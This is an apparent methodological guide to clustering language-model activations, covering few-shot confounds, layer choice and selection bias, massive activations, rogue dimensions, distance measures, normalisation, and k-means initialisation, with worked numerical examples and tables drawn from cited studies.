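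Prompts from the same subject share five examples, which could produce subject clusters even if the model had done very little with the final question. Suppose early attention averages over the prompt, and all six questions are equally long. The final question then makes up a sixth of the average and the shared examples make up the rest, so two prompts from the same subject would differ by only a sixth as much as they would without examples. If we divided the 9,181 questions into 57 random groups and gave each group its own five examples, the activations might well cluster by group too, even though the groups would be meaningless.

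Two details fit this explanation. First, the ARI and the overlap both rise with the number of examples. If the examples are chosen at random, two one-example prompts from the same subject share their example a fifth of the time, two-example prompts share 40% of their examples on average, and five-example prompts share all of them. Second, the five-example peak comes at layer 3 or 4 of 32, where activations should still be close to the wording of the input. Doimo and colleagues instead suggest that a longer, relevant prompt lets the model identify the subject more accurately and at an earlier layer. Both effects could be present.

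The paper has no control that separates the effect of a question's subject from the effect of its examples. Such a control could give every question the same five examples, so that shared text can't distinguish the subjects. It could also take each question's examples from a different subject and test whether the clusters follow the question or the examples. Doimo and colleagues say that more varied contexts would strengthen their findings. They repeated the analysis on about 6,700 questions from other sources and again found an ARI above 0.8 between clusters and subjects, but that experiment also lacked the control.

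The closeness of related subjects doesn't show whether the questions or the solved examples produce the grouping, since solved examples about statistics also resemble solved examples about computer science. The results without examples are better evidence that the questions themselves produce some grouping by subject, but that grouping is much weaker. It could also come partly from the first line of the prompt, which names the subject and may have been kept when the examples were removed. The paper doesn't specify whether it was.

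This objection applies much less to the grouping by answer in fine-tuned models, because those prompts had no examples and questions with the same correct letter had no particular text in common.

### Is the middle best?

Layers also differ in how useful their vectors are. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text vectors, covering classification, clustering and reranking of search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. An earlier comparison, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), also found that choosing the best intermediate layer improved average accuracy by at least 2% in three models.

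Skean and colleagues link the advantage to compression, which they measure with an entropy. They take the activations of all the tokens in one text and calculate the eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to eigenvalue *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Two directions with shares of 64% and 36% have an entropy of 0.65, and e^0.65 is about 1.9, so the activations make almost full use of both directions. With shares of 99% and 1%, the same calculation gives about 1.06, close to a single direction. In Pythia, a family of GPT-type models, the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, and the drop is larger in larger models. Skean and colleagues think these layers filter out noise while preserving what matters about the text.

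A sharp drop in entropy can't be necessary for intermediate layers to beat the last layer, because they do so in BERT, where entropy stays high throughout. Low entropy also doesn't have to mean abstraction. A massive activation at the first token would make one eigenvalue much larger than the others and produce the same drop.

The idea that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token has better support. Skean and colleagues also tested five image models, and in four of them performance kept improving up to the final layer. The fifth, AIM, performed best in its middle layers. It is trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token.

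"Middle" is only a rough guide. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a comparison in which a multilingual model's vectors for different languages grew more similar until about three quarters of the way through the model, then less similar. The review concludes that the first and last layers deal more with the particular language, and the layers between them more with concepts. That is a reason to start a study of topic between the ends. But a good benchmark score, like a good probe score, doesn't guarantee that the clusters will match the topic labels.

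### When two scores disagree about the best layer

Li, Shi and colleagues wanted vectors that group instructions by task and ignore their subject matter, which is close to grouping by procedure. In *Instruction Embedding* (2024), they labelled instructions mostly by verb and noun, so that "write a story" is one task whatever the story is about. They then ran k-means on 3,291 instructions from 145 tasks, with the number of clusters set to 145. As a preliminary test, they compared four ways of choosing layers in Llama 2, always with the last token:

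| Layers used | Silhouette | ARI with tasks | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.245 |
| Last layer | 0.109 | 0.187 | 0.310 |
| Average of first and last layers | 0.112 | 0.183 | 0.316 |
| Average of last two layers | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.315 |

(The published layer table gives 0.245 and 0.310 as the ARI for the middle and last layers, but its ARI and purity headings seem to be swapped. The paper's main results repeat the figures for the last two layers, with 0.181 as the ARI and 0.315 as the purity. The table here follows the main results.)

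Of the four options, the middle layer has the best silhouette score and the worst agreement with the task labels, whichever heading is right. The silhouette presumably scores the k-means clusters without using the task labels, so the middle layer could have neater clusters because the instructions there group by subject or wording. A researcher who used the silhouette to choose a layer for studying tasks would pick the one whose clusters match the tasks least.

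All four silhouettes are close to zero, so the clusters overlap heavily in every case. Li and colleagues also don't report how much the scores vary between runs of k-means, so the difference between 0.132 and 0.109 may not mean much. The drop in ARI from 0.187 to 0.126 is larger in proportion, and the middle layer also ranks last on two other measures of agreement with the labels.

This conflicts with Skean and colleagues' finding that intermediate layers do better, although Li and colleagues tried only one intermediate layer in one model. The contents of the last layers also depend on what the model is about to write. Llama 2 tended to repeat an instruction when left to continue it. When Li and colleagues wrapped each instruction in a prompt that ended "the task of the given instruction is:", the ARI for the average of the last two layers rose from 0.18 to 0.48. With this prompt, the model's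 next words should name the task, and the late activations grouped accordingly. The added text was identical for every instruction, so shared text can't explain the improvement, though it might with the MMLU examples.

A suitable prompt can make late-layer activations cluster by procedure. These clusters show that the model can identify the procedure when prompted to, but not that it groups instructions by procedure when it simply carries them out.

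### The best layer depends on how the vectors were made

The choice of layer depends on the readout and the surrounding text. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this for single words, using eight chat models and 5,000 common English nouns. In the main task, a model was given one noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. The researchers repeated this until every noun had appeared with every other, so that they could calculate the similarity of any two nouns from the model's choices.

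They then used the activations at each layer after layer 0 to calculate how similar the same nouns were, and correlated the two sets of similarities. They obtained the activations in four ways. Three used a single prompt, such as "What is the meaning of the word" followed by the noun, or the instructions for one of the word tasks. The fourth averaged the noun's activations across 50 ordinary sentences from the web.

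The models, nouns and choices were the same in both comparisons. With the three single prompts, the activations agreed best with the model's choices about 30% of the way through the network. With the average over 50 sentences, they agreed best at about 72%. In a 32-layer model, these depths are roughly layers 10 and 23.

The average also agreed less well with the choices, with a correlation of 0.31 in the early and middle layers, compared with 0.47 for the single prompts. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over natural sentences weakens the word's signal by mixing its different senses and the topics of the sentences. That seems plausible, though they did not test why the best layer moved so far towards the output.

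So a layer that worked well in one study may not suit another that prepares its vectors differently, even with the same model. Asking which layer "holds the meaning" also makes little sense without specifying how the researcher extracts it. The measured agreement concerns similarities between pairs of words, not clusters, but clustering depends on the same similarities.

### Picking the layer with the clearest clusters

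The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, so running the analysis on all 32 layers and reporting the score of the layer with the clearest clusters will probably overstate how clustered that layer is.

Suppose the true silhouette score is 0.10 at every layer, and the sample of texts adds normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The score at a layer chosen in advance will average 0.10. The highest of 32 independent scores will average about 0.14, because the largest of 32 such errors is typically about two standard deviations above zero. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors aren't independent. If the 32 layers behave like eight independent ones, the highest score will still average about 0.13.

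The effect on agreement with labels can be much worse in a small dataset. With the four example problems, a random split into two pairs has a one in three chance of matching procedure exactly (an ARI of 1). Over ten independent layers, the chance of at least one perfect match is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%, so a researcher who reported only the best layer would almost always report perfect grouping by procedure even if the activations were noise.

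With thousands of texts, random error is usually small. Luck can't account for the ARI of 0.82 that Doimo and colleagues found on 9,181 questions, even though they drew their cluster trees at the layers with the highest ARI. Skean and colleagues found that the best intermediate layer beat one fixed layer by 16%, averaged over 32 tasks. Picking the best of many layers favours the intermediate layers somewhat, but is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

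Even with a large dataset, the choice of layer can decide the conclusion. In the invented example at the start of this section, grouping by topic has a perfect silhouette score at layer 4, and grouping by answer scores 0.68 at layer 30. Both scores are correct, but a researcher who searches for the layer that best matches a set of labels will report grouping by topic or by answer depending on which labels they used. The first result supports the claim that the activations at layer 4 group by topic, but not the broader claim that the model groups problems by topic.

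The simplest remedy is to choose the layer before looking at any clusters, perhaps based on an earlier study with the same readout and similar prompts. This removes the inflation completely, but the chosen layer may be a bad one. The gap between 30% and 72% depth in the word study suggests how easily that could happen.

A second remedy is to choose the layer on one set of texts and report its score on another. If layer 12 has the best silhouette on the first half of the texts, the paper reports only its score on the second half. The two halves must not share near-duplicates, templates or sets of examples, or some of the luck in the first score will carry over to the second. Other choices, such as the wording of a prompt, need the same split. Li and colleagues compared six wordings of their prompt, with ARIs from 0.25 to 0.48. The scores in their main result are identical to the chosen wording's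 scores in that comparison, so they evidently chose the wording and reported its results on the same data. The inflation is probably small here, because the differences between wordings were large and another prompt scored almost the same as the chosen one, but testing the chosen wording on new instructions would have removed the doubt.

Showing every layer is often the best option, because it avoids having to choose and lets readers see how the grouping changes with depth. Doimo and colleagues did this for both subjects and answer letters, which let them show a change from one to the other. A match that holds across many neighbouring layers is more convincing than a spike at one, although smoothing can make a spike look broader. The main curves from Doimo and colleagues average over two consecutive layers, and their appendix gives the unsmoothed versions.

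If a single best score is still needed, the researcher can compare it with the best scores that arise by chance. To get these, the researcher shuffles the labels among the texts, records the highest ARI across all 32 layers, and repeats the process many times. The comparison is fair because the real score and each shuffled score are both the highest of 32. If the researcher also searched over readouts or numbers of clusters, each shuffled run must repeat that search.

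## Scaling the vectors and choosing a distance

After choosing a readout and a layer, the researcher has to decide how to measure the distance between two vectors. A single coordinate with values in the thousands can affect that distance more than all the others combined, and language models routinely produce values that large.

### Massive activations

A *massive activation* is an extremely large value in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers write them into the residual stream. They stay there through most of the model because the middle layers typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama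 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the second layer writes the values and the 31st removes them. The values are therefore largest in the middle layers, which often give the most useful vectors.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that the values appear abruptly, at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. From that layer on, the activation at the first token has nearly the same length and direction for any text, and it changes little from one middle layer to the next.

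The MLP does most of the amplifying. For the affected coordinates, Sun and colleagues show that its output is roughly

output ≈ λ × (*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the token's rescaled activation, *s* is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. A token with twice as much of its activation along *s* gets four times the output. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same *s*, so they become huge together and in nearly fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost nothing along *s* and remain ordinary.

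The first token is different because causal attention lets it attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same transformation to it in every text, and this transformation turns almost any starting vector towards *s*. When Sun and colleagues put every entry of each model's vocabulary in first position, more than 98% of them developed massive activations in all seven models. The same entries rarely did so later in a text. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) offers some support for this explanation, reporting that the first token's activations looked like those of any other token in the encoder of T5-3B, where attention runs in both directions.

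Full stops, newlines and other delimiters can also carry massive activations. In early layers, several attention heads (the parallel units of attention) put most of a delimiter's attention weight on the delimiter itself. It therefore takes in little information from its context, much like the first token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to.

These tokens often become *attention sinks*, which draw a large share of attention whatever their content. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no other token is relevant. Before each attention step, the model rescales every activation to a standard length. If a few coordinates account for nearly all of an activation's length, the rescaled vector is close to zero everywhere else and almost identical in every text. This gives the head a fixed target for the leftover weight.

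Massive activations make sinks easy to form but aren't necessary for them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding an extra rescaling step after each attention and MLP block in one of them. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of sink frequency fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. The severity of the problem therefore depends on a model's design, so a procedure that works for one model may fail on another.

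### What one token does to an average

Suppose the first token's activation always has length 1,000 and points in the same direction, *u*. The other tokens have activations of length 20 in random directions. These numbers are invented, but a gap of this size is realistic.

In the average over *T* tokens, the first token contributes 1,000/*T* along *u*. The other *T* − 1 activations partly cancel, so their sum has a length of about 20√(*T* − 1), and they contribute 20√(*T* − 1)/*T*. Two texts with nothing in common except the first token then have a *cosine similarity* (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) of about

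1,000² / (1,000² + 20² × (*T* − 1))

| Tokens in each text | Contribution of first token | Contribution of all other tokens | Cosine of two unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 9.4 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.0 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 50 | 4.4 | 0.992 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.1 | 0.985 |

The cosine would be about 0 in every row if the first token were excluded. With that token included, each text would need about 2,500 tokens before the cosine fell to 0.5.

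This happened in August 2026, when Cárdenas Piepereit averaged the activations for individual words in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* and found a cosine of about 1.000 for nearly every pair, including random pairs. The first token in the sequence caused this, and the study then excluded that position in its GPT-type models. The problem should be worst for single words, because they have so few other tokens to dilute the first.

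When nearly all pairs of texts have a cosine around 0.99, that value is weak evidence that two texts are similar, and a threshold such as "similar if above 0.9" labels every pair similar. The high values themselves do less harm to clustering. If all the texts have 20 tokens, the first token adds the same vector to every average, which leaves the straight-line distances between texts unchanged. The cosines squeeze into the range from 0.992 to 1 but keep roughly the same order. Because k-means and the silhouette score depend on relative distances, most groupings would survive.

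Differences in text length distort distances far more. A 10-token text has a component of 100 along *u* and a 40-token text has 25, so they are at least 75 apart whatever their content. Two unrelated 10-token texts are only about 8.5 apart. Adding one token to a 10-token text moves it by 9 along *u*, which is farther than replacing all of its content would move it.

Of the four example problems, the two listing problems have 12 words each and the two equation problems have 19. If we count each word as one token, the first token contributes 83 to the average for each listing problem and 53 for each equation problem. With random content in all the other tokens, length is the only systematic difference between the vectors, yet grouping by procedure has a silhouette score of about 0.78 and grouping by topic about −0.39. K-means would separate listing from solving perfectly, and the researcher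 could easily conclude that the model organises problems by solution method.

A last-token readout avoids the first token but may still include a massive activation. If some texts end in a delimiter with a massive activation and others don't, the two groups will form clusters very far apart.

### Which tokens to leave out

The obvious solution is to drop the first token before averaging. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how well this works. They were studying sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, but their measurements apply equally to clustering. They calculated how much of the variance in a middle layer's activations lies along the first principal component (PC1) for about 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then recalculated it with certain tokens left out.

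With the invented numbers, PC1 would have 96% of the variance. If one token in a hundred has length 1,000 along *u*, the variance along *u* is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. The other tokens add only about 396 in total, spread over many directions.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
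| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position works extremely well in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual start marker, but it hardly helps in Pythia or Qwen. Llama needs a different rule if the software leaves out the start marker, because some token other than the first, perhaps a delimiter, must then carry the extreme values. In Gemma, however, leaving out the marker nearly removes the problem.

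Another test suggests that Qwen's extreme values appear at different positions in different texts. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's value along PC1 with an average while the model was running. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average over all tokens raised the prediction error from 2.60 to 4.61, but the average for each position left it at 2.60. Llama's predictions therefore depend heavily on this value, but a researcher can learn almost nothing from it about the text except a token's position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the overall average raised the error from 2.58 to 8.44, and the average for each position still raised it to 4.44, so position alone doesn't determine the value there.

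A better rule for such a model is to leave out tokens with unusually long activations. In the related Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every activation more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8% of the tokens and cut PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. But the threshold needs checking at each layer. At layer 30, a cut-off of either five or ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, while a cut-off of twenty times removed no tokens.

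PC1's share of the variance also changes abruptly with depth. In Pythia-160M, it is 21% at layer 1, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3, then falls to 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it stays around 4% or 5% at every layer. A researcher who compares clusters at layers 1 and 3 may therefore find a difference that comes from massive activations rather than from anything the model has computed about the texts.

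If a model has no start marker, leaving out the first token removes part of the text. This would leave nothing of a single-token word, but the loss is usually small for texts of a few dozen tokens. After any exclusion, it makes sense to recalculate PC1's share of the variance and check whether the texts' positions along PC1 still follow their length. If they do, the clusters will probably follow length too.

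### Cosine and Euclidean distance

*Euclidean distance* is ordinary straight-line distance. For two vectors *x* and *y*,

distance = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths:

cosine = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …) / (‖*x*‖ × ‖*y*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Doubling one of the vectors doesn't affect it but generally changes the Euclidean distance between them.

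The two measures are closely related. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖*x* − *y*‖² = ‖*x*‖² + ‖*y*‖² − 2(*x* · *y*)

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms are 1 and the inner product is the cosine, so

‖*x* − *y*‖² = 2 − 2 × cosine

On unit vectors, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance always rank pairs in the same order. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and a cosine of 0 to a distance of 1.41. When Okcu and colleagues scaled their sentence vectors to length one and ran k-means, they were in effect clustering by cosine.

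Whether to discard a vector's length depends on what it reflects. Length can reflect how strongly a feature is present, which is worth keeping, or the number of tokens, which usually isn't. When Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) plotted raw activations in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, the long activations at the first position hid the structure among the other tokens. They either left that position out or scaled every activation to length one, and they note that cosine distance isn't sensitive to unusually long vectors.

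That is true of single activations, which they plotted, but not of averages, because the first token has already dominated the average by the time the researcher calculates a cosine. In the 20-token example, scaling each average to length one leaves unrelated texts with a cosine of 0.99. If the researcher instead scales each token's activation to length one before averaging, the first token counts for no more than any other, and the cosine falls to 1/20, or 0.05. This order is defensible because the model also rescales each activation before using it in the next block. But it reduces the influence of any token with a large activation, including tokens where the model represents something strongly.

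Cosine distance doesn't remove the effect of text length either. After scaling the averages to length one, two unrelated 40-token texts are 0.18 apart, but a 40-token text is only 0.14 from an unrelated 10-token text. The short texts lie close to the common direction *u*, so they are the nearest neighbours of the long texts regardless of topic.

Very short vectors cause a similar problem for Euclidean distance. In a space with many dimensions, two vectors of length *L* in unrelated directions are about 1.4*L* apart, but each is only about *L* from a vector near the origin. The short vector is therefore a near neighbour of almost everything. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) demonstrates this with GPT-2's token embeddings. The estimated intrinsic dimension around each token had a median of 52 and exceeded 300 for 22% of tokens. When the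 shortest tenth of the vectors were removed, the median fell to 24 and no token exceeded 300. Scaling all the vectors to the same length instead gave the same median. Earlier work had taken the very high values as evidence about the shape of the space. Density-based clustering can depend on such estimates, as in the MMLU study by Doimo and colleagues, so it is worth looking for very short vectors as well as very long ones.

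### Rogue dimensions

An early warning about cosine came from Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*. They noticed that the formula is a sum, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated separately:

contribution of coordinate *i* = *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (‖*x*‖ × ‖*y*‖)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the contributions from each coordinate. For (10, 1) and (10, −1), the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The first coordinate contributes 0.99 and the second −0.01. If we delete the first coordinate, the cosine becomes −1, so vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction now point in opposite directions.

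Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four models from 2018 and 2019. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine of two random tokens was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In the two XLNet layers they listed as having the highest similarities, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%. They called these coordinates *rogue dimensions*. A rogue dimension is unusually large or variable across tokens in general, whereas a massive activation belongs to particular tokens. The two often occur in the same coordinates.

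A large coordinate that has the same value at every token raises all cosines by about the same amount and doesn't change which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also tested whether rogue dimensions affect the differences between pairs. They deleted the top coordinate and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. In the last layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% after one deletion but 23% after three, so a list of the most similar tokens would depend heavily on whether those three coordinates were included.

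But deleting the same coordinates hardly changed the next-token predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. So a coordinate can dominate the clusters while contributing almost nothing to what the model does at that layer.

It is less clear what these coordinates represent. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates respond strongly to the full stop and to the first position. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links them to how common a token was in the training data, at least in BERT and RoBERTa. If so, raw distances could group mathematics problems by whether they contain rare words such as "perimeter", which would look like a grouping by topic.

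Rogue dimensions don't seem to explain every case of high similarity between random tokens, although Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that such similarity is essentially an artefact of them. The review *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) cites a finding that multilingual BERT lacks English BERT's outlier coordinates, but its activations still point disproportionately in some directions. A shared direction can also be spread across many coordinates, in which case deleting the largest few won't remove it.

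### Centring, standardising and removing components

Researchers have three common ways to reduce the influence of dominant directions. *Centring* subtracts the average vector of the collection from every vector. *Standardising* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has a variance of 1:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − mean of coordinate *i*) / (standard deviation of coordinate *i*)

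Removing a leading component means subtracting each vector's projection onto it. If *v* is PC1 with length 1 and *x* is centred, the result is *x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*.

Any of these can reveal a grouping that a few large values were hiding, and any of them can also remove a real one. The four problems have the vectors (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 0) and (4, 3), with topic in the first coordinate and procedure in the second. Under Euclidean distance, the treatments give these silhouette scores:

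| Treatment | Grouped by topic | Grouped by procedure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Centring | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Standardising | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Removing PC1 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

Centring doesn't change the Euclidean distances between points, because it moves them all together. It does change cosines, which depend on where the origin is. For the pen problem and the long rectangle, centring changes the cosine from 0.6 to −0.28. Centring also removes whatever the texts have in common, including real information. If every text is a mathematics problem, the "mathematics" direction mostly disappears. That is fine for comparing the problems with each other, but it doesn't show that the model has no such direction. Cosines after centring also depend on the collection, so adding a hundred poems would change the cosine between two of the problems.

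Standardising removes the original difference in size between topic and procedure, 4 against 3, so k-means no longer gives more weight to either. In a real model the effect goes further. A coordinate that clearly separates two groups has a high variance because it separates them, and standardising shrinks it, while a coordinate that contains only faint noise expands until it counts just as much. A clear grouping in a few coordinates could become hard to find among thousands of noisy ones. If the researcher calculates the standard deviations over individual tokens without first removing the massive ones, those few tokens would make the standard deviation of their coordinates so large that differences among the ordinary tokens there would shrink to almost nothing.

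Removing PC1 is the most drastic option, but it may be appropriate in a model where PC1 mostly reflects massive activations. In the four problems, PC1 reflects topic, so removing it turns a weak grouping by topic into a perfect grouping by procedure. Removing leading components until the expected clusters appear can therefore produce almost any result.

PC1 can contain useful information even when it mostly reflects massive activations. Delisle and Tan predicted several quantities from the activations with and without PC1. In GPT-2, removing PC1 did not affect predictions of how common the current token is. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it reduced the explained variance in the next token's surprisal from 55% to 19%. Position may account for some of that drop, since the token after a start marker may be hard to predict. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) argues that outlier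 dimensions hold knowledge specific to a task, so removing them is a particular concern for anyone looking for procedures.

Most of the evidence on which treatment works best comes from tests on words. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the models' similarities with human ratings of word pairs. Standardising did best overall and improved the match in nearly every layer. Subtracting the average helped in most places but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a lot from token to token. Removing the top seven components usually helped, but the result depended heavily on how many they removed, and in GPT-2's last layer it made no significant difference however many they removed. Replacing each value with its rank among the vector's coordinates also helped everywhere, since a value in the thousands then counts only as the highest rank.

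After standardising, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. Some of the apparent advantage of middle layers may therefore come from the distance measure rather than from what the layers contain. The test covered only single words in four small, old models, so it doesn't overturn the broader results of Skean and colleagues. But comparing layers by raw cosine partly measures how badly rogue dimensions distort the cosines in each layer.

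Some researchers go further and try to make the vectors *isotropic*, meaning spread equally in all directions. This is a strange goal for finding clusters, because two groups that are far apart produce extra variance along the line between them, so equal variance in every direction limits how distinct any groups can be. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows formally that strict isotropy under a standard measure requires the absence of clusters. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites work in which greater isotropy did not necessarily improve clustering. Higher isotropy therefore does not prove that a treatment has worked.

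### Comparing neighbours instead of distances

Another approach is to ignore the size of distances and look only at which texts are closest to which. This is common in comparisons of two models, where the coordinates have nothing to do with each other. *Mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment* lists the *k* nearest neighbours of each text in both models and calculates the average overlap:

alignment = average over texts of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

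If a text's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in the other, its overlap is 2/3. Moving an outlier ten times further away usually leaves these lists unchanged but can completely change a measure based on distances.

Cárdenas Piepereit compared this measure with two others in 2026. *CKA* (centred kernel alignment) calculates the inner product of every pair of centred vectors within each model, then measures how well the two tables match. *Procrustes analysis* rotates one model's points to fit the other's as closely as possible and scores the fit. The study used vectors for words from 24 pairs, taken from the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5. It repeated the comparison on untrained copies of the models, with random weights, as a null baseline.

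| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Procrustes | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

CKA and Procrustes give near-perfect similarity for two untrained networks and almost none for two trained models. The nearest-neighbour measure gives the more plausible order, with the trained pair more similar. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few coordinates with very large values, which are more dominant in the trained models. The reversal occurred even though the study had already excluded the first position in Qwen2, which is consistent with the 99.7% that remained in Qwen-2.5-7B, a different model.

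Outliers may explain why the trained models score so low, but the untrained scores of 0.8 and above probably have another cause. With few points and many coordinates, random vectors are all about equally far apart, so two such sets look alike because neither has any structure. For 48 unrelated random vectors of 1,000 numbers in each model, the standard CKA formula gives about 0.95. Some versions of CKA correct for this, but without a correction, a high score on so few words is poor evidence of similarity, as the untrained baseline shows.

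The choice of measure also affected a second conclusion, that the type of attention shapes the middle layers. The CKA scores suggest that it does, because the three GPT-type models in the study were more similar to each other (0.16 to 0.42) than to FLAN-T5 (0.11 at most). But the nearest-neighbour scores overlapped almost entirely, at 0.19 to 0.43 among the GPT-type models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5, so the evidence is weak.

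The untrained comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't establish that nearest neighbours are always the better choice. Finding neighbours also still depends on a distance. If text length dominates that distance, the neighbours will be texts of similar length, or short texts that are close to everything. Neighbour lists also leave out how far away each neighbour is, so they can't show on their own whether two groups are clearly separate.

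### An unresolved case in GPT-2

*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang et al., 2021) reported isolated clusters in the activations of several language models, including GPT-2. Most vectors in these spaces had seemed to lie in one narrow cone, and the paper presented the clusters as a more constructive way to see the space. GPT-2 has massive activations at the first token, so some of its clusters might simply be those tokens.

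No published study seems to have tested this directly, but there is good circumstantial evidence. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Ning and colleagues found that first-position activations in GPT-2 are also far longer than the rest. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* describes the same concentration in the related models GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. A sample of tokens from many texts would therefore include a small, tight group far from everything else, with one member per text. If Cai and colleagues' sample included first tokens, we should expect at least one isolated cluster.

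This wouldn't explain every cluster Cai and colleagues found, and it explains little about BERT, which has no causal attention. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) divided the activations with k-means and centred each cluster. BERT and RoBERTa then became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 did not, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests that the reason may be their use of cosine similarity to measure isotropy.

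For GPT-2, colouring the points by their position in the text would show whether an isolated cluster consists of first tokens. Repeating the analysis without those tokens would show which other clusters remain.

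## Running k-means and choosing the number of clusters

After deciding how to measure distance, the researcher runs a clustering algorithm, usually k-means. K-means is fast and easy to describe, and it returns exactly as many clusters as the researcher requests. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, warns that getting the requested number of clusters falsely suggests success.

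### How k-means works

K-means looks for *k* centres that keep every point close to its nearest centre. It tries to minimise the sum of squared errors (SSE):

SSE = sum over all points of (distance to the nearest centre)²

Finding the lowest possible SSE is impractical for large datasets, so most software uses a shortcut, which Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, set out in these steps:

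1. Pick *k* of the points at random as the starting centres.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

Neither step can increase the SSE, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. Suppose the four problems are at (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 0) and (4, 3), and *k* = 2. If the starting centres are the coins and the whole-number rectangles, the pen joins the coins and the long rectangle joins the whole-number rectangles. The centres move to (0, 1.5) and (4, 1.5), and no problem changes cluster. The problems are then grouped by topic, with an SSE of 9. If the starting centres are the coins and the pen, the centres move to (2, 0) and (2, 3), and the algorithm stops with the problems grouped by procedure and an SSE of 16. Of the six possible starting pairs,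 four lead to the grouping by topic and two to the grouping by procedure.

The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest SSE. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) used ten starts in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*.

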